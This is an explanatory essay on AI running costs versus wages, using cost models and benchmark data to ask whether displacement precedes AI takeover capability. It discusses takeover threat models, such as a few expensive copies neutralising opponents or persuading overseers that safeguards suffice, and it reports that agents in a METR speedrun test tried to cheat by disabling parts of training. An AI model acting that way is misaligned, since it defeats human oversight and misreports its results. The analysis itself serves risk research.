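# AI running costs and human wages as a limit on job displacement and on AI takeover

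## What does the argument claim?

A modern AI model costs money to train and then to run. During training, large banks of chips spend weeks or months processing text and other data and adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer pays for this once. Running the trained model, which engineers call *inference*, costs money with every use, because chips must compute each word of each answer. The *inference cost* is made up of the computing power this takes (*compute* for short, counted in operations, chips or chip-hours). Customers usually pay a price per token (a word or a fragment of one). For a company that runs a model on its own machines, the cost is chip time.

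Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that training a model is like an employee's time at school and university, while inference is like the time the employee then spends on the job. An employer who allows a thousand minutes for a client report will normally get a better one than an employer who allows ten. Similarly, on many tasks, a model often does better when it has the compute to draft, check and revise before it answers. Developers have relied on this method, called *inference scaling*, since OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024. A developer who improves a model with more training pays for most of the improvement in advance, but improvement from more inference has to be paid for again at every use.

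A *copy* is one running instance of a model, working on its own task. Whoever holds the weights can start as many copies as the available chips can run, and pays for each. To compare that cost with a wage, economists need a common unit. The natural one is the *human-equivalent hour*, the amount of work a skilled person does in an hour, whether a person or an AI does it.

*Labor displacement* means that employers use AI in place of paid workers. It happens through many separate purchasing decisions, each based on comparing the cost of AI with the cost of a worker. *Cost parity* is the point at which using AI to do a task to the required standard, including checking and failed attempts, costs the same as paying a worker. *Takeover* is a different kind of event, in which AI systems gain control over people and institutions that people cannot reverse. A *takeover-capable* system could attempt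 this with a real chance of success, whatever it costs to run. The term covers only ability, and whether such a system would have any motive to try is a separate dispute.

### Premises and conclusion

The argument that connects these ideas has four premises:

1. Employers replace workers on a large scale only when AI costs about as much as the workers do, or less.
2. The first AI system with a given ability may cost more to run than people who have that ability.
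3. A takeover attempt is one project. It needs a budget large enough for that project, and a low price per hour is unnecessary.
4. The attempt might succeed with only a few copies.

If all four hold, AI could become able to attempt a takeover before mass automation pays.

Few economists would dispute that employers wait to automate until AI is cheap enough, although the exact break-even rule is more complicated than a comparison of hourly rates. An opinion piece in GeekWire, a technology news site, describes a version of the argument from economists at the trading firm Citadel Securities. They argue that companies rushing to automate everything at once drive up demand for compute, and therefore its price, until paying a person becomes cheaper and automation stops. This limit would do much less to restrain someone who needed only a few copies of an AI for one purpose, because doubling the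 price of chips would only double a small bill.

Surveys of AI experts have included the price condition in their questions. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a 2023 survey that kept this definition, and the combined forecast of its 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047. These dates are for machines that are both better and cheaper than human workers, though people often quote them as forecasts of when AI will match humans. Machines that could do all the same work at a higher cost might exist earlier, but the surveys did not measure how much earlier.

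In a 2016 report for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, Luke Muehlhauser treated cost differently when forecasting job displacement and loss of control of AI. Someone interested in the job market, he wrote, might forecast when machines can replace median-skilled workers in 70% of occupations "at human cost". For loss of control, the forecaster should instead pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis, and ask when a machine will match a worker at the 90th percentile "at any cost". His own general milestone allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker it matched, or $500,000 an hour for a worker paid $50 an hour.

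### Why the first capable AI might be expensive

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) is the best-known recent statement of this premise. It argues that with inference scaling, there may be an initial period in which human-level AI exists but costs more than the equivalent human labor, because each further tenfold increase in the compute used per task may raise the running cost by up to ten times. The older expectation was that if developers reached human-level AI by training ever larger models, the first such system would probably cost much less than human labor, and its owner could put it to work at a large profit and spend the profit on chips for more copies. "Human-level" is hard to define because AI is already far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, so Ord suggests asking, for each job, whether the first system that does it better than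 people will cost more or less than the wage.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord illustrated the idea with numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 took roughly 100 times more training compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more than GPT-3. If AI with transformative effects is two more such steps away, a factor of 10,000, and the gains have to come from inference because larger training runs no longer deliver them, a system that would have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. Employers would try to shift all kinds of jobs onto a human-level system that cost ten cents an hour, but Ord said one that cost $10,000 an hour might not affect things very much at first.

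The conversion from training to inference is less exact than those round figures suggest. Ord's paper offers a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first stage of training and, until recently, was by far the largest. By this rule, replacing four missing orders of magnitude of pre-training takes 4 ÷ 0.7, or about 5.7, orders of magnitude of inference, which is a factor of roughly 500,000 rather than 10,000. The two figures presumably differ because a model that had gained its ability through pre-training would be larger, and so would also cost more to run. Ord mentions that extra cost in the interview but does not do the full calculation. Either way, the increase in inference is enormous, and his scenario assumes that most new compute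 goes into use rather than training.

The idea that the first capable AI would strain its owner's budget predates language models. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented a version of it at a conference in 2010, and Sandberg summarized it in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system should appear close to the limit of what researchers can afford, with little compute to spare for more copies. If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for them, and the first human-level system arrives when chips are cheap and plentiful enough for its owner to run many copies at once. So the premise that early human-level AI will be expensive to run depends on which bottleneck applies. A field that advances by spending more and more on compute looks closer to the hardware-limited case, though a sudden gain in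 efficiency could still produce a surplus of computing power.

Developers can also use training to reduce high running costs. In a reply to *Scaling inference*, a LessWrong post written soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the main use of an expensive reasoning model is to generate training data for its successor. The developer keeps the expensive model in-house, trains the next one on its best answers, and ends up selling a model that is both better and cheaper. Ord discusses the same process, using DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as an example. DeepMind repeatedly trained the program's network to predict the moves that the same network chose with the help of a computation-heavy search. By the end, the network played at a professional level without any search, at a rating of 3,055. With search it reached 5,185, far above any human, so much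 of its strength still depended on searching at each move.

It is not yet clear whether the process works for language models. In October 2025 Ord wrote that the absence of any visible success by the labs "should give pause". If the process works well, the period of high running costs will be short. It will also be hard to observe, because according to Gwern outsiders may never see the intermediate models. A company could then have a very capable, very costly system while everyone else saw only the products on sale.

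### Why a high price might not prevent a takeover

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), a revision of Ord's paper for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, contains a passage that comes close to the premise about budgets. Ord considers someone who steals a model's weights. If the thief wants to run the model for millions of customers, high inference costs make the theft much less attractive, because running the model is still the largest expense. A thief who needs high performance on only a few tasks is in a better position. Ord's example is someone seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. That person can use a lot of compute on a few questions, and inference scaling even helps, because it brings more models up to the required standard.

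In a passage on regulation in the February version, Ord had already made the related point that someone might scale up inference by a factor of 100,000 for a few important tasks and suddenly operate at the level of a new tier of model. He added a limit that applies equally to takeover. Many techniques for using extra inference reach a plateau, after which spending more on compute does not improve performance.

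Ord was writing about governance and misuse, specifically laws that single out models by training compute, the security of weights, the structure of the industry, and people who might use a model to do harm. He did not state the takeover argument in the form given above, in which the AI system itself needs only a few copies, whatever they cost.

Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise about price. He suggested that when a superhuman AI that might want to take over first appears, the world will not have enough compute to run the number of copies a rebellion would need, and that researchers can pay to study it in the meantime. Ord broadly agreed, and added that the price would not stay high forever. Wiblin's reassurance depends on a takeover needing a great many copies. Someone who thinks a few would be enough can accept everything Ord says about cost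 and become more worried. *Scaling inference* takes a position between the two, arguing that costly first systems make it much less plausible that hundreds of millions of human-level copies could outmaneuver humanity, but slightly raise the concern about systems that are smarter than people rather than merely numerous.

Kokotajlo (2020) made the full argument four years before Ord's paper, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that AI could put humanity past a "point of no return" before economic growth sped up, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and then get cheaper. Speeding up the whole economy may require automating many jobs, and therefore AI that costs less than people, but the real power behind a political faction might be "a single very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day". In another of his scenarios, a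 human-level system costs $10,000 per hour of thought and neutralizes its opponents while it is still too expensive to transform the economy.

Kokotajlo uses both prices to illustrate a possibility, not as estimates, and he says his arguments are not conclusive. His point of no return is also easier to reach than takeover. He means the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could come about if a system merely persuaded those in charge that existing safeguards were good enough, even if it could not seize control of anything.

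### A weak form and a strong form

People who accept the conclusion may mean either a weak or a strong form of it. The weak form is that high running costs do not protect against takeover. An AI system too expensive to replace an accountant could still be dangerous if someone can pay to run it and a few copies are enough. This would hold even if AI stayed that expensive for only a month. It also means that AI's lack of effect on growth figures so far does not show that transformative AI is years away, a common inference that Kokotajlo was writing against.

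According to the strong form of the argument, there will be a long period in which AI is dangerous but still too expensive to replace most workers. Beyond the four premises, this requires that AI gain the skills needed for a takeover while running costs are far above wages, and that those costs then fall slowly. In the interview, Wiblin roughly guessed that costs would fall somewhat less than tenfold a year. Even at that rate, a cost of $10,000 an hour would fall to an ordinary wage within a few years.

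Cheaper and less capable AI might also displace many workers first. In the version of the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Kokotajlo added the objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some acceleration in growth should come earlier. He replied that by the time AI has automated, say, 30% of human tasks, it may well have automated enough of them to make a point of no return possible. This is an adequate defense of the weak form but a problem for the strong form, because an economy in which machines do 30% of what people used to do has already had very large labor displacement.

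## When is it cheaper to use AI than to pay a worker?

How much displacement happens before AI becomes dangerous depends on when AI passes the cost test in the first premise. The price of running a model is only part of that test, and a small part for much office work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people with AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) on the same tasks. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. An employer saves that money only if the agent's work is good enough to use, and checking it also costs money.

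### The break-even rule

Suppose the computing for one attempt at a task costs $10, and half of all attempts produce a usable result. The employer then pays for two attempts, on average, to get one usable result, so the inference cost is $20. In general, the inference cost per usable result is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. This assumes that each new attempt is as likely to work as the first. A model can't do some tasks at all, and repeated attempts at those only add to the cost.

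Someone also has to check which attempts are usable. If a person reads every attempt, the cost of checking each one has to be divided by the success rate too. Checking costs less when a program can reject the failures, as automated tests do for some software, because a person then reads only what passes.

Errors that checkers miss cost money later. The expected cost is the chance that an error gets through multiplied by the cost of fixing it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the example of a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The tool is worth using only if fixing an error takes less than 600 minutes of work (18 ÷ 0.03). Only the extra errors count, since people make mistakes too. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) builds this into a formal rule by adding a charge for risk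 to the worker's cost and to the AI's. The AI replaces the worker only if its total is lower.

The last part is the cost of setting the system up, which the employer spreads over all the tasks the system will do. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) illustrates this for specialists who check a company's models. With a set-up cost of $100,000, running costs of $100 per task and staff who cost $150 an hour, the system must save 67 hours per task to break even if the company has 10 tasks for it. With 20 tasks it must save 34 hours on each, and with 50 tasks, 14 hours.

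Putting the parts together, AI is cheaper when:

(inference per attempt + checking per attempt) ÷ success rate + expected cost of missed errors + set-up cost ÷ number of tasks < hours of work × full hourly cost of the worker

### One task worked through

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work, provides figures for most of these quantities. Other professionals compared unlabeled results from each model and a person. Across 220 tasks, the person needed an average of 404 minutes, which cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86. An attempt by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the person's cost, before accounting for quality. Graders preferred its work to the person's 39% of the time.

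Dividing 76 cents by 39% gives $1.95 for each usable result, and adding the review brings the cost to $222. If, for illustration, three in every hundred finished results still contain an error that costs $1,000 to fix, the average cost rises by $30 to $252. If setting up the system costs $100,000 and the company has 1,000 such tasks, setup adds another $100 per task. The total is then $352, just under the person's $361.

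The result is sensitive to both the success rate and the volume. The table shows the cost per task with everything else unchanged.

| Share of attempts that are usable | 500 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $577 | $477 | $387 |
| 39% | $452 | $352 | $262 |
| 60% | $375 | $275 | $185 |
| 80% | $338 | $238 | $148 |

If AI succeeds 25% of the time, it costs more than the worker at any volume, because the company pays reviewers to read three rejected drafts for every good one. At an 80% success rate, AI is cheaper even for 500 tasks.

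Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the cost if the model gets only one attempt, which the expert reviews, doing the task personally if the result is not good enough. GPT-5 then made the work 1.18 times cheaper, far less than 474 times. GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5% of comparisons, made it more expensive. Leaving out the costs of set-up and missed errors, using a model saves money on these tasks once its success rate passes about 24%, which is the cost of an attempt and its review divided by the cost of having the expert do the task.

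The price of computing hardly matters in this example. Had GPT-5 been free, a reviewed, usable result would have cost $221 instead of $222. But at a success rate of 39%, and ignoring set-up, AI becomes more expensive than the expert once an attempt costs more than about $43. That is roughly $6 for each hour of the expert's work, compared with a wage of about $54. At a success rate of 80%, the limit rises to about $27 an hour. So while people have to check the work and reject some of it, a system whose inference costs as much as a wage is still much more expensive overall than the worker. This supports the strong form of the argument, because costs have further to fall before employers replace many workers.

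The GDPval figures probably understate the model's performance in one way, because they treat every losing result as a failure, although the most common rating for GPT-5's losing results was "acceptable but subpar". They overstate it in another way, because the tasks came with full instructions and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the instructions.

Checking AI output costs much less for some kinds of work than for others. A client can usually judge a picture quickly, while an expert needs an hour or more to check a legal memo or a financial model. *ServImage* (2026), a benchmark of commercial image jobs, estimated that a company could save about 82% of its outsourcing costs by using the best image model first and paying designers to redo the failures.

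Checking time also falls as AI models improve, but slowly. Lijo models a sensible checker who takes an average of five minutes to find an error. Cutting the AI's error rate to a tenth saves this checker only about 12 minutes per task. If a missed error wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that an AI is that reliable, the employer would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

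### Why parity comes at different times for different jobs

The rule also depends on what workers cost, which is more than their wages. In June 2026, US employers paid an average of $49.46 for each hour that civilian employees worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Wages and salaries made up $33.85 of this, and benefits such as paid leave made up the other $15.61. A full-time worker in private industry cost $54.00 an hour, and a part-time worker in leisure and hospitality cost $17.21. GDPval used wages alone. Including benefits would raise the cost of both the expert's and the reviewer's time, so it would barely change the success rate at which AI becomes cheaper than the expert.

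Pay varies so much that AI cannot match the cost of every worker at the same time, even if it were equally good at every job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in March 2024 a worker at the 10th percentile of wages cost an employer $17.64 an hour, the median worker $34.91, and one at the 90th percentile $88.96. An AI system that cost $80 per human-equivalent hour, including checking, would undercut only the best-paid workers. To undercut nine workers in ten, its cost would have to fall to about a fifth of that. This would take around eight months if costs fell tenfold a year, or about a year and a half if they fell threefold a year.

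Set-up costs widen the gap between high-wage and low-wage work. A system that saves two hours of work per task, after allowing for checking and errors, recovers a $100,000 set-up cost after about 930 tasks if the worker costs $54.00 an hour, and after about 2,900 if the worker costs $17.21. Developers charge similar prices for tokens around the world, while pay differs severalfold between countries, so a system that costs less than a customer service agent in Ohio may cost more than an agent in Manila.

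Both sides of the comparison can change. US compensation costs rose 3.4% over the year to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and increases like this make AI slightly more attractive each year even if its own cost stays the same. Workers who face competition from AI can also accept lower pay, which delays the point at which AI becomes cheaper. But an employer may pay more than a worker's wage for a system that works all night or finishes a week's analysis in an hour. Part of that value is hard to compare with a wage because no employee could have provided it.

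### What wages become if AI can do every job

The rule so far treats the price of computing as given. If AI could do most kinds of work, demand for chips would change that price, and economists would need a model of the whole economy to work out the effects. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) provides one. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, has sat on an advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.

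In his model, people or computers can do any piece of work:

work done = human labor + compute used ÷ α

Here α (alpha) is the amount of compute needed to replicate one unit of that kind of work, and it is infinite if no computer can do the work. By his definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when α is finite for every kind of work. Automating everything is then feasible, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how much compute each job would use and what else that compute could do.

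Suppose that replicating an hour of bookkeeping takes five chip-hours, and that a chip-hour produces $6 of value in its best other use. Having a person do that hour of bookkeeping frees $30 worth of computing. No employer would pay the bookkeeper more than $30 an hour, because the chips could do the job for that. Competition between employers will push the wage up towards $30, because at any lower wage a person costs less than the chips. In general, the wage equals the value of a unit of compute multiplied by the compute needed to replicate the worker's skill. The exceptions are jobs that the economy can keep growing without expanding, which pay less. Restrepo suggests that hospitality and the arts may be examples. People can keep doing these jobs indefinitely, because so many people are available to do them that chips are better used elsewhere.

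The $6 price of a chip-hour in the example can differ from what the chip-hour costs to produce. If AI developers urgently want chips for research and would get $60 of value from each hour, replicating the bookkeeper costs $300, even with the same chips and software. A company that owns its chips also gives up $300 by using them for bookkeeping, because it could rent them out instead. The Citadel Securities argument about a rush to automate relies on this effect.

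Restrepo describes two extreme paths to AGI. On the first, compute is plentiful but the software is still being developed, so companies automate each task as soon as someone discovers how, and pay for the people who did it can drop suddenly. On the second, the software exists but chips are scarce, so companies first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and wages in the affected jobs fall gradually. The first premise of the takeover argument matters most on the second path, because capable systems exist before employers find them worth using. Restrepo says the real path could mix the two.

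Restrepo's figures make an initial shortage of chips plausible. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second, citing an estimate from early 2023, and the human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. The world's capacity would then equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Capacity has grown since, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. But an economy with so little capacity would not start by automating bookkeeping. When Restrepo adds research to the model, the efficient plan for an economy that is behind in science gives research an extra share of compute during the transition.

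The model is heavily simplified. It leaves out failed attempts, checking and set-up costs, and assumes that enough compute can replicate any kind of work, including a therapist's. Employment figures might not capture the displacement it describes, because people whose work AI takes over move to other tasks or accept lower pay, and nobody remains unemployed. Total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but wages' share of national income shrinks towards zero.

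### How much work was worth automating in practice

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed attempt to apply a break-even test across a whole economy. It covered computer vision, or systems that interpret images. The researchers used the US Department of Labor's database of occupations to identify 420 tasks that mainly require a person to look at something. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running one over five years, and compared that cost with the pay of the workers at each firm.

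The researchers give the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating this would save around $14,000 a year. They assumed that a typical system cost $1,765,000 to develop and $242,840 a year to maintain, so it is cheaper for the bakers to keep doing the checks.

Across US businesses, only 23% of the pay for vision tasks, or 0.4% of all pay, went to work that was worth automating. Making data and computing free and cutting the engineering to a small team raised the share only to 49%. Scale made a much bigger difference, with 88% of vision pay worth automating if one system could serve every firm in the country. If a system were twice as valuable as the worker, for example because it could also cover a night shift, the firm-level share would rise from 23% to 30%. This suggests that paying extra for convenience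 moves the break-even point only modestly.

The obstacle in this study was the cost of building a separate system for each task at each firm, whereas in Ord's argument it is the cost of running the systems. Running costs in the study were very low, since a chip that rented for $0.34 an hour could process about 50 million images in that time. The set-up cost per customer falls as more customers share it, and a general-purpose language model can work in many firms with little adaptation. High running costs do not shrink in this way, because every additional task adds to the bill. The 23% figure is therefore a poor guide to how long expensive inference would delay automation.

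*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, also considered automating only part of a task. It found that the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first, so the cheapest choice is often a moderately good system, with people handling what it cannot. At individual firms, automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, including 8.4 points from partial automation. This percentage and the earlier study's do not show a trend, because the later study used a different method and took its computing and data costs from the earlier one.

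Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their own calculation for shared systems weakens this conclusion, because if a single service covered the whole economy, automation would be worth its cost for tasks that make up 99.6% of vision pay, and full automation would be the best choice for 95.8%. Their case for lasting collaboration between people and AI therefore depends on companies building separate systems, but most companies don't buy language models that way. Even so, the tasks computer vision could take over account for less than 4% of all US pay.

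### Do employers wait for parity?

The first premise would fail if employers replaced large numbers of workers with AI that cost more than the workers did, which can happen when employers don't see the full cost. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes an AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save 12 minutes per task compared with someone who checks properly, but dealing with the extra errors turns this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. One AI reviewer is weak evidence about managers, but Lijo also cites a study of consultants working on a task that AI was poorly suited to.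 Those who used AI finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that unchecked AI work will become more common. More compute and accumulated knowledge keep making automation cheaper, while checking becomes more expensive because it depends on scarce experts and the results of long tasks take time to show. Companies then have a strong incentive to skip the checks and let hidden risks build up. The argument is theoretical, but comparing a company's AI costs with wages does leave out errors that customers or the public pay for. When others pay for the errors, a company can profit from replacing a worker before AI is cheaper for society as a whole, so displacement could come earlier than a full accounting would predict.

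Companies can overlook the cost of AI errors because it comes late and often falls on someone else. This matters less for the takeover argument than it first appears to, because companies get a monthly bill for inference. An employer might mistakenly adopt a careless system that costs $2 an hour, but is unlikely to adopt one that costs $10,000 an hour to do the work of a $54-an-hour employee. The premise that companies won't pay more for AI than for a worker therefore holds best for inference costs, which are the costs the takeover argument depends on.

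AI can also match the cost of a worker without displacing many people. Under the premise, low cost is necessary for replacing workers on a large scale but need not be enough. The worker may keep the part of the job that the system does badly, or accept lower pay, as in Restrepo's model. Companies also change slowly. Svanberg and colleagues point to organizational inertia, resistance from staff and the expense of persuading thousands of separate firms to buy a shared service. In their simulations, a shared service whose reach grew by 20% a year would bring significant automation of vision tasks within a decade, while one growing by 5% a year would need several decades to reach its full potential.

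## What does AI work cost today, compared with a person's?

GPT-5's attempts at GDPval tasks cost 76 cents each, or 11 cents for each hour a person would need to do the same work. Another estimate puts the same model at $120 an hour on two-hour software tasks, as much as a human engineer. The two estimates cover different work and count different costs. The gap between them matters for the takeover argument, because its second premise is that the first AI with a given ability may cost more than people who have it.

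Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. Each AI model made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people had needed. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

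### Ord's hourly rates

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) examines how much models cost per hour of human work on tasks at the limit of their ability. METR's time horizons had grown exponentially for seven years, but the number of tokens models generated per task had also grown about 100,000-fold. If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, each new record costs more per hour than the one before. Ord compared such records to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

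To answer the question, Ord used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent per task, on logarithmic scales, and includes a curve for people. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR runs a model until more spending stops improving its results, and sometimes continues far past that point.

On a chart like this, every constant hourly rate is a straight line with a slope of 1, because twice the money buys twice the hours. Cheaper rates are further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the constant-rate line that just touches its curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest where they touch, a point he calls its "sweet spot". Up to this point, spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by more than 10%, and beyond it, by less than 10%. He also marked where each curve levels off, which he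 defined as the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold he notes is somewhat arbitrary.

| | Hourly cost at its lowest, or on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the limit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Grok 4 (from the company xAI) | $0.40 | $13 where the curve levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
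| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, matched Grok 4's low of $0.40, so the models' cheapest points differed by a factor of 100, while their time horizons differed by a factor of only about 15. Costs also rose steeply with task length for a single model. GPT-5 cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and about $240 on a two-hour task, which is 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. At its limit, o3 cost nearly three times as much per hour as the engineer and failed half the time.

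Ord found "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that for some models they were already close to human costs. If the rise continues, he expects real-world AI use to fall further and further behind METR's trend, because each new ability will at first be too expensive to use. The strong form of the takeover argument depends on a delay like this.

Ord's main caveat is that the true costs of OpenAI's reasoning models might be several times lower than estimated. They looked much more expensive than models from Anthropic and xAI, and METR appeared, from its page, to have estimated their prices from those of the older o1. If the true costs were a quarter of the estimates, GPT-5 would cost $30 an hour on two-hour tasks and o3 about $88 an hour at its limit, so both would be cheaper than the engineer. The apparent trend would also weaken, since o3 is the most expensive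 model in his comparison.

The chart has other weaknesses. Some curves jump at the end because those models submitted their answers only at the last possible moment, so it is hard to see where the curves level off. Ord had only a few models, compared cost with time horizon rather than release date, and did not calculate a trend line. On a later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, longer horizons also go with greater use of compute, but OpenAI's models are closer to the others.

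### What successful runs cost

Nine months earlier, Kwa and colleagues had made a comparison much more favorable to AI. They valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 working hours. More than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost for the same task, or under about $14 for each hour the person would have needed. They took this as a sign that developers could spend much more on compute for each task and still compete with people on price.

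These results can both be right because they measure different things. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful runs. Including failures would raise the cost, perhaps doubling it for tasks at a model's 50% horizon if failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. Their chart of success against spending also has no cost data for o3 or o4-mini, the newest OpenAI models in the study. In Ord's analysis, o3 had the highest rates.

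Ord's method divides the spending needed to reach a time horizon by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon when it can spend up to $240 on any task, the method gives a rate of $120 an hour. But the horizon is an estimate based on tasks of many lengths, and raising the limit may have lengthened it mainly by letting the model finish a few six-hour tasks. The two-hour tasks it solves might cost $5 each. An employer with many two-hour tasks could set a much lower limit, accept a few more failures, and pay far less than $120 an hour. Ord's rates near the plateau are therefore closer to the cost of a model's last gain in ability than to its typical cost.

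*Expenditure on Agents* (2026), a note from METR, supports this reading. It reports that, broadly speaking, AI agents either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. Relatively few tasks are possible for an agent but more expensive than having a person do them. Spending a little on agents solves many problems, but spending more soon stops helping, whereas people keep making progress as they spend more time.

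The 2026 METR note is the strongest evidence so far against the second premise. A long period of dangerous but uneconomic AI would require many tasks that AI can do only at a higher cost than people, and the note finds few. However, the note describes today's agents, while Ord's scenario is about developers who find ways to keep turning extra inference into extra ability. If they succeed, the number of feasible but expensive tasks would grow.

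The comparison also depends on which person would do the work. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave problems from one of METR's own software projects to outside contractors and to the project's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a contractor 81 minutes and a maintainer five. At $143.61 an hour, the contractor's time would be worth $194 and the maintainer's $12, so an AI that made the fix for $10 would save $184 compared with the contractor and $2 compared with the maintainer.

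Maintainers in the experiment took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each AI solution, and contractors took eight. For the five-minute fix, checking a single attempt could take a maintainer most of the time needed to do the work. METR's main tasks leave out this checking time because a program scores every answer, but real work rarely has such a program.

### The 2026 models

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon* to compare people and AI agents on work where more spending produces more progress. It is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

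METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *METR introduces a new metric*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps since May 2024. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR warns that this figure is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that did not work.

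The agents started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human work behind the project was worth an estimated $250,000, so an agent was the better choice for only a tiny part of it.

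This looks like the pattern in *Expenditure on Agents*, where early gains are cheap and more money eventually achieves little. But the contest was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it ended. METR did not test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer steps on average, which would lower its costs, but this is a company's claim about its own product.

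New models may change what AI can do more than they change its price. In a 2026 study quoted by METR (2026), Jessica McFadyen and colleagues gave successive models different amounts of compute and found that the gains from one generation to the next came "mainly from greater task reach and reliability rather than improved efficiency". In other words, newer models completed tasks that older models would have failed at almost any price. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, they may be affordable from the start.

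### Professional work outside software

GDPval tests AI models on a wider range of work than software. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the professionals who supplied its tasks had 14 years of experience on average. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's headline claim was that leading models did the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts.

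That headline covers only the models' running time and token prices. With expert review included, GPT-5 costs $222 per usable result, or about $33 per human-equivalent hour, compared with $54 for the professional. If reviewing Claude's work also cost $86 per attempt and every tie counted as usable, review alone would cost $181 per usable result, half of what the professional costs.

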